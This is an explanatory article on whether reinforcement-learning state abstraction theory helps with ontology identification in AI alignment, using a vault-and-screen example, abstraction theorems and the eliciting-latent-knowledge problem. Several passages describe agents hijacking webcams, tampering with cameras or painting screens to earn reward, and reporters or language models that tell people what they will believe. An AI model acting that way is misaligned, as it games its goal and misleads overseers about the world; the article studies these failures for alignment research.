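# Does state abstraction theory address the hard part of ontology identification?

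## What are state abstraction and ontology identification?

State abstraction is a technique from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by acting and receiving rewards. It makes a detailed model of the world coarser by treating groups of states as single states. The theory gives conditions under which an agent can do this without losing what matters for its decisions. Ontology identification is a problem from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A machine that learns its own model of the world will represent the world in its own format, so a designer who wants it to protect a diamond or a person has to find what represents that diamond or person in the model.

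State abstraction and ontology identification both involve a function from a model's detailed states to the coarse states people use to express their goals. State abstraction theory has theorems about such functions, but people disagree about whether those theorems help anyone find the right function.

### Models, maps and rewards

Most of the theory describes an agent and its world as a Markov decision process. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines this process with six parts. The first two are a set of states, each a complete configuration of the world, and a set of actions. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. A reward function R assigns a number to what happens. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier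 one, and a starting distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

The agent follows a policy, a rule that picks an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and an optimal policy maximizes this value. Abel's example is a textbook grid four cells wide and three high, with one cell blocked, which leaves eleven states. The agent has four moves. Entering the top right-hand corner earns +1, entering the cell below it earns −1, and every other step earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward ten steps later is multiplied by about 0.90.

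In a Markov decision process, the agent always knows which state it is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process, part of the state is hidden, and the agent receives only an observation, a signal that depends on the state but may not reveal which state it is. What counts as hidden also depends on the observer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers' feedback in training cannot depend on it directly. The system may still be able to infer sunshine from its effect on the measurements.

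A state abstraction is a function φ, called the abstraction map, that sends each state s of a detailed ground model to a state φ(s) of a simpler model. Each coarse state stands for all the ground states that φ sends to it. Abel illustrates this with a wide hallway that has an exit at the far end. The ground model tracks the agent's position across the hallway (N values) and along it (M values), which makes N × M states. Only progress along the hallway matters for reaching the exit, so a map that drops the sideways coordinate leaves M coarse states and still allows optimal behaviour.

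Coarse states need transitions and rewards of their own before they make a working model. The usual recipe, which also appears in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017), a paper that Abel co-wrote, averages over the ground states in each group. The weights w(s) sum to 1 within a group, and the coarse transition probabilities are

T_φ(c′ | c, a) = Σ w(s) T(s′ | s, a), summed over all s in c and all s′ in c′.

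This average can mislead when two ground states in the same group behave differently under some action, because the coarse model then predicts a blend that is true of neither. State abstraction theorems give conditions under which a map does no harm to decisions. One of their central requirements, the transition condition, is that ground states sharing a coarse state must have, under each action, the same probabilities of reaching each coarse state, which rules out such blends.

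In reinforcement learning, the reward is normally defined on the ground states. Abel takes the reward R as part of the ground model and judges an abstraction map φ by how much less value the best policy over coarse states achieves than the best policy overall. In alignment, people instead define a reward r in their own coarse terms, such as r = 1 if the diamond is in the vault and r = 0 if it is not, and the machine needs a reward on the states of its own detailed model. The abstraction map provides this "lifted" reward, R(s) = r(φ(s)). A map is correct if its coarse states are the ones that the people specifying r meant. An incorrect map also gives a well-defined reward, but for something other than the goal they intended.

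### The diamond maximizer

An ontology, in this literature, is the set of states and objects a model uses to describe the world. An agent's goal may refer to items in its ontology. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) pointed out that if the agent then upgrades or replaces that ontology, the old goal may have no clear meaning in the new one, and called this an ontological crisis. Ontology identification is the wider problem of finding the things a goal refers to inside a world model whose representation nobody knew when they wrote the goal.

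The standard illustration is a machine that makes as much diamond as it can. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* (Arbital was a reference site with many articles on alignment) explains that diamond suits the purpose because it has a crisp physical definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons. The designer doesn't have to convey anything as intricate as human welfare, and has unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, called "unreflective", the agent runs on a computer that is separate from the world it acts on, and it meets no other agents like itself. This removes some puzzles about self-reference and about predicting one's own copies. Ontology identification is then plausibly the main difficulty left.

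If computing power is unlimited, the natural starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) sets it out in a single formula. AIXI considers every computer program that could be its environment. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs a sequence of observations and rewards. AIXI discards the programs that contradict what it has received so far and weights each remaining program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. A finite variant, AIXI-tl, considers only programs shorter than l bits that run in less than time t.

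If the agent maximises the amount of diamond instead of reward, it must work out, for each surviving program, how much diamond there would be after each possible action. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* argues that no general rule can extract that number from a program. The designer knows what a program's output means because it has to match the bits from a sensor such as a webcam, but no similar constraint fixes the meaning of the steps in between. A program might contain an atom-by-atom simulation of the room in a format nobody has seen before. In an extreme case that Arbital describes, it might simulate another vast universe where an advanced civilisation tries to guess the next bit, and use those guesses to make its predictions. Anything resembling "diamond" would then be in the thoughts of simulated beings.

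Rewarding pictures of diamonds would avoid the difficulty, because pictures are part of the output. But an agent with that goal can do very well by taking control of its webcam and feeding it pictures of diamonds.

Designers may not know what the world is ultimately made of, and so not know what a diamond ultimately is. Or they may know exactly what a diamond is but not how the agent's model represents one. Arbital counts both kinds of ignorance as part of the ontology identification problem, and uses a case from the history of physics to show how a goal that looked safe can fail.

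Suppose the designers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, and they restrict the agent to hypotheses in which the world consists of indivisible atoms. Each atom has a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The goal is to maximise the number of type-6 atoms whose list contains exactly four other type-6 atoms. These are easy to count within any of the hypotheses, but the real world has nuclei and quantum fields, so none of the hypotheses describes it directly. According to Arbital, the simplest hypothesis that fits the data would probably be a world of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, also made of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in that imagined outer world, and it is far from obvious what it would do in ours.

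The commonsense response is for the agent to conclude that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls the formal counterpart of this step utility rebinding, and the article offers no candidate formula for it. The step can also involve a value judgement. Once the model contains neutrons, something has to settle whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon for the agent's goal.

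Arbital expects the problem to arise long before an AI discovers new physics, when a learning system finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds and the designers' old way of identifying them stops working. Even without such a change, a practical agent would need models at several levels, such as one with wings for aerodynamics and one with atoms for chemistry. Demski and Garrabrant observe that models at different levels do not match perfectly, and they think it fair to say that everything humans value exists only in the high-level models. They see this as an advantage, because people can keep their values when their theories of physics change. But if a machine plans in a detailed model, someone has to express the goal in terms of that model, which is what a lifted reward does.

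One commenter on the Arbital article doubts that the diamond maximizer is a good guide to the real difficulty. The commenter thinks the problem is an artefact of the example, because diamond is so easy to define that designers are tempted to specify a model of the world by hand and point to the diamond in it. The commenter considers that approach a dead end for other reasons, and argues that a system that learned from experience what a word refers to could use the same mechanism again after its model of physics changed. The commenter still accepts that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world.

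### A vault with four states

We can pose the problem exactly in a much smaller world. A vault may or may not contain a diamond, and a screen outside may or may not show one. Each state is a pair of digits, the first for the diamond and the second for the screen, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so (0,1) is an empty vault with a diamond on the screen. The agent has four actions. "Wait" changes nothing. "Restore" puts the diamond back, and the screen shows it. "Neglect" loses the diamond, and the screen shows an empty vault. "Paint" makes the screen show a diamond and leaves the vault unchanged. Every outcome is certain, so all transition probabilities are 0 or 1.

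| Current state | Wait | Restore | Neglect | Paint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1,1): diamond in vault, diamond on screen | (1,1) | (1,1) | (0,0) | (1,1) |
| (1,0): diamond in vault, none on screen | (1,0) | (1,1) | (0,0) | (1,1) |
| (0,1): empty vault, diamond on screen | (0,1) | (1,1) | (0,0) | (0,1) |
| (0,0): empty vault, none on screen | (0,0) | (1,1) | (0,0) | (0,1) |

No action leads into (1,0) from any other state, so the world is only ever in that state if it starts there.

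The diamond map keeps the first number of each pair and drops the second, so it groups (1,1) with (1,0), and (0,1) with (0,0). The screen map keeps the second number and drops the first, so it groups (1,1) with (0,1), and (1,0) with (0,0). If the people in charge want the diamond in the vault and write r(1) = 1 and r(0) = 0, then the diamond map is the correct map.

Lifted through the diamond map, this reward is 1 in (1,1) and (1,0). Lifted through the screen map, it is 1 in (1,1) and (0,1). The two lifted rewards agree exactly when the screen is accurate. Suppose the agent starts in (0,0), the discount factor is 0.9, and at each step the agent receives the reward for its current state. Restoring the diamond and then waiting forever has a return of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 under either reward. Painting the screen and then waiting forever has a return of 9 under the screen reward and 0 under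 the diamond reward. So an agent with the screen reward has no reason to prefer restoring to painting, and it would paint if painting carried a slightly smaller penalty.

The people outside see only the screen, so the screen map is identical to their observation. The machine's model covers all four states. The state names in the table show what the states mean, but a learned model would be more like four unnamed patterns of activity and a record of which pattern follows which under each action. Ontology identification would mean working out which two patterns represent states with a diamond. There are 16 ways to assign the labels 0 and 1 to four states. Of these, 14 use both labels, and only one is the diamond map.

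### Two views of what the theory offers

The literature rarely presents the disagreement over state abstraction as a single debate, so readers have to piece it together from reinforcement learning theory, writing on AI alignment, and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Writers in these fields often give a premise for one of the views without stating the view itself.

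According to one view, state abstraction theory assumes the hard part is already done. Its theorems start from a ground model that somebody has written down and a map that somebody has proposed. In alignment, the ground model is whatever the machine learned, in a format nobody chose, and the map from it to human terms is missing. Jong and Stone (2005) wrote in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* that earlier reinforcement learning results applied only when someone already had the model, or when a user checked the conditions by hand and supplied the abstraction. They proposed a way to discover abstractions automatically. In a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's,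 and called this closely related to ontology identification. Recent formal work on eliciting latent knowledge still sets the mapping aside. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model and the true model of the environment share the same variables, and they leave open what an honest answer would be about a variable that maps to nothing in the agent's model.

The opposing view is that a condition on maps is useful even before anyone has found a map. The transition condition and its relatives specify what coarse states must be like for a coarse model to predict the world and guide action properly. A designer who cannot yet find the diamond in a learned model could still test each proposed map against the condition, reject those that fail, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. Arbital suggests a similar line of research. If designers understood the form of a model well enough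 to know what a carbon atom must look like in it (six each of three smaller kinds of part, bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron), they could write a program that searches for that pattern without knowing in advance where the model stores it, and rerun the program after every update. Arbital's suggestion concerns descriptions of structure in general. The opposing view adds that such a description should include abstraction theory's conditions, because a correct map must satisfy them whatever format the model uses.

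## What do the theorems prove, and what do they take as given?

Whether abstraction theory can help with ontology identification depends on what its conditions guarantee and what someone must already know to check them. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) gives the standard account of the exact conditions. Researchers had already proposed many ways to group states, and the paper sorts these methods into five types according to what two ground states must have in common before a map may send them to the same coarse state.

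Most of the types refer to the value of an action. Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted reward of an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. Q*(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that behaves optimally after the first action. The optimal value of a state, V*(s), is the highest Q* of any action in that state, and an optimal policy always picks an action that attains it.

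### Five types of abstraction

The table below also covers two ways of using a map. In planning, the agent builds the coarse model and computes an optimal policy for it. In Q-learning, the agent has no model and learns from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the previous coarse state and action towards the reward it received plus γ times its highest estimate for any action in the new coarse state.

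| Type of map | What grouped states share | Planning | Q-learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model-preserving | Expected reward and probability of reaching each coarse state, for every action | Optimal in the ground model | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q^π-preserving | Q^π(s, a) for every action and policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q*-preserving | Q*(s, a) for every action | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
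| a*-preserving | The optimal action and its value | Optimal | May not converge, but the learned policy is optimal |
| π*-preserving | The optimal action | Can be suboptimal | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

The model-preserving type, bisimulation, combines the transition condition with a requirement that grouped states earn the same expected reward under each action. Abel restates the theorem that every map of one type also belongs to every type further down the table. Model-preserving maps therefore have to keep the most distinctions, and π*-preserving maps can drop the most.

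A small example shows how the top two rows differ. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, one state gives a reward of 0.9 now and nothing afterwards, and another gives only a reward of 1 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, both states have value 0.9. A Q^π-preserving map can group them, but a model-preserving map can't, because their immediate rewards differ.

The ordering also needs the small qualification that "every policy" means every policy that treats grouped states alike. In the vault, (1,1) and (1,0) both contain a diamond, but an agent that waits in one and neglects the diamond in the other would get very different returns in the two states.

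In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman use a grid world to show how the lower types differ. Each state has four variables: two coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. The colour and the counter have d possible values each. One action advances the counter and always gives a reward of −1. Another advances the colour and gives a reward of −1 minus the current colour number. All three maps they compare drop the counter. The Q*-preserving map keeps the colour because the value of the colour action depends on it. The a*-preserving map drops the colour because neither the best action nor its value depends on it. The π*-preserving map keeps only X. The number of states grows with d² in the full state space and with d under the Q*-preserving map, but doesn't depend on d under the other two. However, an agent that plans with X alone ends up with a suboptimal policy.

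Planning can fail even when all the states in a group have the same best action. Suppose an agent can go left into a room with a prize of 10 or right into a room with a prize of 1, and going right also gives an immediate reward of 1. The best action in both rooms is to open the box, so a π*-preserving map may group them. With equal weights, the coarse model has a single room with a prize of 5.5. Both moves lead there, so the planner goes right to collect the extra 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, it gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 instead of the 9 it would have got by going left.

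Abel nonetheless lists π*-preserving maps with a value loss of zero, because Abel measures the loss of the best policy that an agent can express in coarse states. "Go left, then open" is such a policy, but the planner doesn't find it. Abel notes that the existence of a good coarse policy is necessary for learning one but not sufficient. This matters for alignment because a theorem that a good policy exists over some set of coarse states doesn't imply that an agent using those states will follow it.

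### Why an optimal coarse policy stays optimal

The guarantee for model-preserving maps has a short proof. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, adapts it from work on bisimulation that Givan, Dean and Greig published in 2003. Write R(s, a) for the expected reward of action a in ground state s, and R_φ(c, a) for the corresponding reward in the coarse model. The map φ must satisfy two conditions for every s and a:

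R(s, a) = R_φ(φ(s), a)

Σ T(s′ | s, a), summed over all s′ in c′, = T_φ(c′ | φ(s), a), for every coarse state c′.

The top line is the reward condition and the bottom line is the transition condition. When both hold, every choice of weights w(s) gives the same coarse model, because the numbers being averaged are all equal.

Now imagine that the agent only counts a limited number of rewards. Let Q₀(s, a) = R(s, a), and for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on let

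Q_m(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V_{m−1}(s′), summed over all s′,

where V_{m−1}(s′) is the highest Q_{m−1}(s′, b) over all actions b. Define q_m and v_m in the same way for the coarse model. The claim is that Q_m(s, a) = q_m(φ(s), a) for every m.

For m = 0 this is just the reward condition. Suppose it holds for m − 1. Then V_{m−1}(s′) = v_{m−1}(φ(s′)), so all the ground states in a coarse state c′ share one value, and we can add up the sum group by group:

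Q_m(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ [probability of reaching c′ from s under a] × v_{m−1}(c′), summed over all c′.

By the two conditions, R(s, a) equals R_φ(φ(s), a) and the probability in brackets equals T_φ(c′ | φ(s), a). The right-hand side therefore equals q_m(φ(s), a), which proves the claim for m.

Since γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, Q_m approaches Q* as m grows. Therefore Q*(s, a) equals the optimal coarse value of a in φ(s). An action that is best in a coarse state is then best in every ground state it contains, so an agent that looks up φ(s) and follows the optimal coarse policy behaves optimally in the ground model.

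The proof uses the two equations and nothing else. It never refers to what the coarse states stand for.

### Maps that also translate actions

Bisimulation compares what the same action does in two states. Ravindran relaxes this with a Markov decision process homomorphism, which has a map f for states and a separate map g_s for the actions available in each state s. The reward condition becomes R(s, a) = R′(f(s), g_s(a)), where R′ is the coarse reward, and the transition condition changes in the same way. In Ravindran's example of a grid that is symmetric about a diagonal, going east from a square A has the same effect as going north from its mirror image B, so a homomorphism can merge A and B and map both moves to one coarse action.

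Ravindran also describes a model with four states, s₁ to s₄, in which bisimulation can't merge any states. In s₂, one action gives a reward of 0.8 and leads to the final state s₄ with probability 0.8, while the other gives a reward of 0.2 and leads there with probability 0.2. In s₃ the two actions are swapped. A homomorphism matches each action in s₂ with the action in s₃ that behaves the same way, so s₂ and s₃ merge and three coarse states remain. To use a policy from the coarse model, the agent takes any ground action that g_s maps to the chosen coarse action. The induction above applies almost unchanged, so the policy is still optimal.

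This matters for alignment because people and machines are unlikely to describe actions in the same way. A person might think of "restore the diamond" where the machine's model contains only motor commands. Homomorphisms remove the requirement that the two descriptions match, but they add a second unknown, the action maps, which someone must also supply. Each coarse action still lasts exactly one step of the ground model, and restoring a diamond by motor commands would take many.

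### Computing the map from a goal

Part of abstraction theory computes a map instead of assuming one. The algorithm in Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997) starts from a ground model and an initial partition, which is a rough grouping that separates the states somebody wants to tell apart. These might be states that satisfy a goal and states that don't, or states with different rewards. The algorithm looks for a group whose members have different probabilities of moving into some other group (or of staying in their own) under some action. It splits that group to remove the difference, and repeats until every group satisfies the transition condition.

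Dean and Givan prove that the algorithm separates two states only when the initial distinctions and the transition condition require it. The algorithm therefore ends with the unique coarsest partition that respects both. If the initial partition separates states with different rewards, solving the reduced model also solves the original one.

In one of their examples, three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C, define eight states. The agent gets a reward of 1 when A is true. If A is false, its chance of becoming true depends on B. B is true at the next step with probability 0.7, whatever came before, and C never influences A or B. The initial partition has two groups, A and not-A. The algorithm splits not-A according to B and then stops, leaving three coarse states: A, not-A with B, and not-A without B. So somebody who could only point out the reward would get back a full list of the other distinctions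 that matter for earning it, which would help a lot in a large model.

The vault shows the limits of this help. If the initial partition separates states by whether they contain a diamond, it already satisfies the transition condition, and the algorithm returns the diamond map. If the initial partition separates states by what the screen shows, the algorithm returns the screen map. If all four states start in one group, the algorithm leaves them there, because a single group trivially satisfies the transition condition.

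The result is different when the goal depends on whether the screen is accurate. The algorithm then starts with two groups, {(1,1), (0,0)}, where the screen is right, and {(1,0), (0,1)}, where it is wrong. Painting keeps the screen accurate in (1,1) but makes it wrong in (0,0), so the algorithm has to split the first group. It also splits the second, because painting makes the screen accurate in (1,0) and leaves it wrong in (0,1). All four states end up separate, so the transition condition rules out the two-state map that records only accuracy.

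In the diamond case, however, the designer has to supply the diamond map itself as the initial partition. A designer who could write that map in the machine's own terms would already have solved the ontology identification problem.

### What somebody has to supply

We can now list the inputs. The table gives what is necessary to apply each result and to confirm that its conditions hold.

| Result | About the ground model | About the goal | The map | Actions |
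| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning with a bisimulation | All transition probabilities | Reward on ground states | Supplied | Same in both models |
| Planning with a Q*- or a*-preserving map | Enough to work out optimal values | Optimal values, which depend on the ground reward | Supplied | Same in both models |
| Planning with a homomorphism | All transition probabilities | Reward on ground states | Supplied, with an action map for every state | May differ |
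| Dean and Givan's algorithm | All transition probabilities | Reward on ground states or an initial partition | Computed | Same in both models |

The value-based types allow coarser maps but are harder to check. Ravindran points out that we can't read the Q* grouping directly off the transition probabilities and rewards, and that we usually have to solve the whole problem to learn which states have equal optimal values. Walsh and colleagues solve several example problems in full, work out which variables the solutions depend on, and then ignore the other variables in new problems of the same kind. They call the time this takes daunting, but justify it by the savings on later problems.

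The guarantee for Q-learning also applies only if the map belongs to one of the right types. The agent can run Q-learning without a model, but somebody still has to establish the map's type from a model, from values, or by a statistical test on experience.

All four rows require information about the goal on ground states, which a designer with an unfamiliar learned model doesn't have.

### When the reward comes through the map

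In alignment, the designer has to rely on a lifted reward, R(s) = r(φ(s)). Take any two ground states s₁ and s₂ that φ groups together. Then

R(s₁) = r(φ(s₁)) = r(φ(s₂)) = R(s₂).

With a lifted reward, states in the same group always have equal reward, even if the map assigns states to groups at random. The reward condition therefore rules out no maps, and bisimulation reduces to the transition condition.

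Slightly richer rewards don't change this. If each action also has a penalty that depends only on the action, grouped states get the same penalty for the same action, so the reward condition still holds for every map. Or suppose the agent gets its reward for the coarse state it enters. The expected reward of action a in s is then the sum, over coarse states c′, of the probability of reaching c′ times r(c′). Under the transition condition, those probabilities are equal for grouped states, so the expected rewards are equal too. The reward condition can now fail for some maps, but only for maps that the transition condition already excludes.

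If part of the reward came from outside the map, it would restrict which states could share a group. For example, if actions burned different amounts of fuel in different ground states, states with different fuel use couldn't be grouped together. We would then know which states differ in fuel use, but not which ones contain a diamond.

The value-based types don't help either. If a map satisfies the transition condition and the reward is lifted through it, the map is model-preserving, and by the ordering theorem it belongs to all five types. The optimal values then also depend on the state only through the map.

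If the environment itself rewarded diamonds, then under "wait", state (1,1) would earn a reward and (0,1) would not. The screen map groups these two states, so it would fail the theory's reward condition. But to run this test, the designer needs to know that (0,1) is worth less than (1,1). For a learned model with unnamed states, this knowledge is part of the missing map.

### The vault with costs

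Suppose the agent plans with each map, still with a discount factor of 0.9. It gets a reward of 1 at every step that ends in the good coarse state, which is "diamond in the vault" under the diamond map and "diamond on the screen" under the screen map. Restoring the diamond subtracts 0.5 from the reward, painting the screen subtracts 0.1, and waiting and neglecting subtract nothing. The agent starts in (0,0), with no diamond and an empty screen.

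Both maps satisfy the transition condition. Under either map, waiting leaves the coarse state unchanged, restoring always leads to the good state, and neglecting always leads to the bad one. The two coarse models differ only on painting, which changes nothing in the diamond model and always leads to the good state in the screen model.

An agent that enters the good coarse state at the first step and stays there earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, minus the penalty for its first action.

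| Plan from (0,0) | Return in the screen model | Return in the diamond model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paint, then wait forever | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Restore, then wait forever | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 0 |

With the screen map, the agent paints the screen and predicts a return of 9.9. With the diamond map, it restores the diamond and predicts 9.5. The theorem holds in both cases. No policy in the full four-state model earns more than 9.9 of the screen reward from (0,0), so painting is optimal for that reward. But the people wanted diamonds, and painting returns −0.1 under the diamond reward. The transition condition makes it safe to plan on coarse states, whether or not those are the states people meant.

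Several natural checks would miss the mistake. The agent correctly predicts that the screen will show a diamond after it paints, because the transition condition guarantees that a coarse model predicts its own coarse states correctly. Comparing predicted returns would favor the wrong map, since its predicted return is higher. More computing power wouldn't help either, because the agent has already found the best plan.

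Watching the agent might not reveal which map it has. If the penalty for painting were 0.6 instead of 0.1, the agent with the screen map would expect 9.4 from painting and 9.5 from restoring, so it would restore the diamond. It would behave like an agent with the diamond map until the penalty for painting fell below 0.5.

### Recent reformulations

Two papers from 2026 rebuild the theory on new foundations, which could change the inputs it needs. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) uses coalgebra, a branch of mathematics that describes a system by what it does in a single step. In its main example, each state produces an output (such as a sensor reading or a reward) and, for every action, a probability distribution over next states.

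An abstraction map is a homomorphism in this sense if mapping a ground state to its coarse state and then taking a coarse step gives the same result as taking a ground step and then mapping. This equation splits into one part about transitions and one about outputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model-preserving maps of Li and colleagues are exactly these homomorphisms. They also prove general results about how safety conditions, value functions and bisimulations transfer between a ground system and a coarse one. Researchers had often proved these results separately for each variant.

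These results still take the ground system, the output function and the map as given. In the vault example, the choice of output determines which map passes. If the output is the picture on the screen, the diamond map fails, because it groups (1,1) with (1,0) and their pictures differ. A designer who insisted on preserving everything the sensors show would therefore reject the diamond map, which is the correct one. If the output is whether the vault holds a diamond, the screen map fails. If the output is a reward lifted through whichever map is being tested, both maps pass.

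Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, computes the map instead of assuming it. Rate-distortion theory is the part of information theory that studies how much detail a compressed description must keep to stay within a given error. Rosas allows an encoder to send each ground state to several coarse states with different probabilities, and compresses actions as well. The error from treating one state and action, (s, a), as if it were another, (s′, a′), is

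|r(s, a) − r(s′, a′)| + γW,

where r is the ground reward and W measures how far apart the two distributions over next states are. The method minimises the information that the encoder keeps plus β times the average error, so a larger β gives a finer abstraction. The agent begins with a coarse abstraction and moves to a finer one once its remaining planning error is about as small as the error that the abstraction causes. If the encoder is deterministic and the error goes to zero, the method recovers bisimulations and homomorphisms.

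The ground reward appears in the first term of that formula, so it is still an input, as are the transition probabilities and the number of coarse states and actions to allow. Rosas discusses a version of the error measure that is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar. In the vault, if r is the screen reward, this version gives zero error for confusing (1,1) with (0,1) under every action, so the method could merge them. If r is the diamond reward, the method could merge (1,1) with (1,0). As in Dean and Givan's algorithm, the reward that somebody supplies determines the resulting map.

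Rosas's experiments also show that the exact conditions can allow little simplification. In three standard test problems (a four-room maze, a taxi that carries passengers, and a maze with a key and a locked door), exact bisimulation gave no compression. Homomorphisms kept 95%, 33% and 20% of the combinations of state and action. Rosas's approximate abstractions reached optimal performance with an effective size of 32%, 16% and 13%. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* similarly observes that exact abstraction gives no benefit when no two situations are exactly alike, which is why much of the theory concerns approximate versions.

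Rosas also tested whether people could interpret the computed coarse states. The test used a ring of two to seven computers, in which a failed machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail and the agent can reboot one machine at a time. On average, the coarse states carried about 0.97 bits of information about how many machines had failed and 1.2 bits about the pattern of failures among neighbouring triples. An engineer might well name these features, which mildly supports the hope that states useful for control will resemble human concepts. But the goal was to keep the machines running, so we would expect the coarse states to track failures. And Rosas could measure the match only because each ground state was an explicit list of which machines were working.

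## Why might finding the map be the hard part?

Unlike Rosas's ring of computers, a learned model doesn't come with readable state descriptions. Anyone who thinks abstraction theory skips the hard part has to show that these descriptions are difficult to obtain, and some of the usual arguments for this are stronger than others.

### Counting the possible maps

A map can send each of n ground states to any of k coarse states, so there are kⁿ possible maps, or 2⁴ = 16 for the vault. A model with ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 ground states, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸) possible maps to two coarse states. With twenty features, the number of maps has more than 315,000 digits.

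The designer can narrow down the possible maps by labelling states, and each label rules out half of the maps that remain. If the designer knows nothing else, finding the map for the ten-feature model takes 1,024 labels, one for every state, which amounts to writing out the whole map by hand.

But designers also know that the concepts people use aren't arbitrary lists of states. Suppose "diamond" is one of the ten features, but nobody knows which one or whether 1 means present or absent. That leaves only 20 maps. Five labels can form 32 patterns, so labels for five well-chosen states can give each map its own pattern and identify the right one. The size of kⁿ alone is therefore weak evidence that the map is hard to find.

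A search among simple maps could still fail if the correct map is not simple in the machine's format, or if people cannot label the states that distinguish it from other simple maps.

### Training on human answers

ARC's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is mainly about the trouble with labels. It starts from a machine that predicts what its cameras and other sensors will show. A planning algorithm then looks for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so the footage looks fine whatever has happened. The prediction model "knows" about the tampering, in the sense that it has to take the tampering into account to predict the footage, but the footage doesn't reveal it.

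The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the prediction model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People answer the question in cases they understand, and training adjusts the reporter until it gives the same answers. Two very different reporters could give those answers. One is a direct translator, which works out what the prediction model's state implies about the diamond, and the other is a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the footage would say.

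*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the same thing in a language model. A model that has learned to give the answers people are most likely to believe will describe itself as completely honest. When they ask for a superintelligent insight, its answer will be that all their problems are the fault of a group they already dislike. If the trainers make sure their own answers contain no mistakes, true answers and answers that match what people believe earn the same reward, so training favors neither.

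For example, suppose people label only the two vault states in which the screen is accurate. They say "yes" to (1,1) and "no" to (0,0), which cuts the 16 maps to four.

| Map | (1,1) | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in the vault | yes | no | yes | no |
| Diamond on the screen | yes | no | no | yes |
| Diamond in both places | yes | no | no | no |
| Diamond in at least one place | yes | no | yes | yes |

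If people label the other two states by looking at the screen, only the screen map fits all their labels, so the extra data leads training to the wrong map. To get the diamond map, somebody has to look inside the vault when the screen is wrong, or at least know that it is wrong.

Requiring the reporter to be honest wouldn't solve this. Even if it always sincerely translated the prediction model's state into English, training could still settle on a translation in which "the diamond" refers to the picture on the screen, because everything people said about the diamond is true under that translation. The map would be wrong because it gives "the diamond" the wrong meaning.

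It is also unclear whether preferring simple reporters would help. A direct translator has to translate from whatever format the prediction model uses, so it may need to grow as that model becomes larger and more sophisticated. A human simulator needs a model of how people judge footage, which doesn't have to grow with the prediction model. If the prediction model is powerful enough, the simplest reporter that fits the labels might be the human simulator.

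Christiano and colleagues consider several strategies for collecting richer data and argue that none solves the problem. The counterexample that remains is ontology identification, which they call a crucial sub-problem. It involves a deep mismatch, such as when people think about the world in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while the machine represents it in terms of atoms. Their method is a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a case where it would work badly. The game is a good way to test whether a strategy is reliable in the worst case, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Training might usually produce a direct translator instead.

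### Can easy cases guarantee the hard ones?

Some researchers who responded to ARC's report asked what a guarantee would require, and set a fairly modest standard. Given the labels for an "easy set" of cases that people can label perfectly, an automatic method must produce a map that never returns "yes" when the true answer is "no", although it may return "no" when the true answer is "yes". The map must also return "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. Otherwise a method could meet the standard by memorising the labels and returning "no" for every other case.

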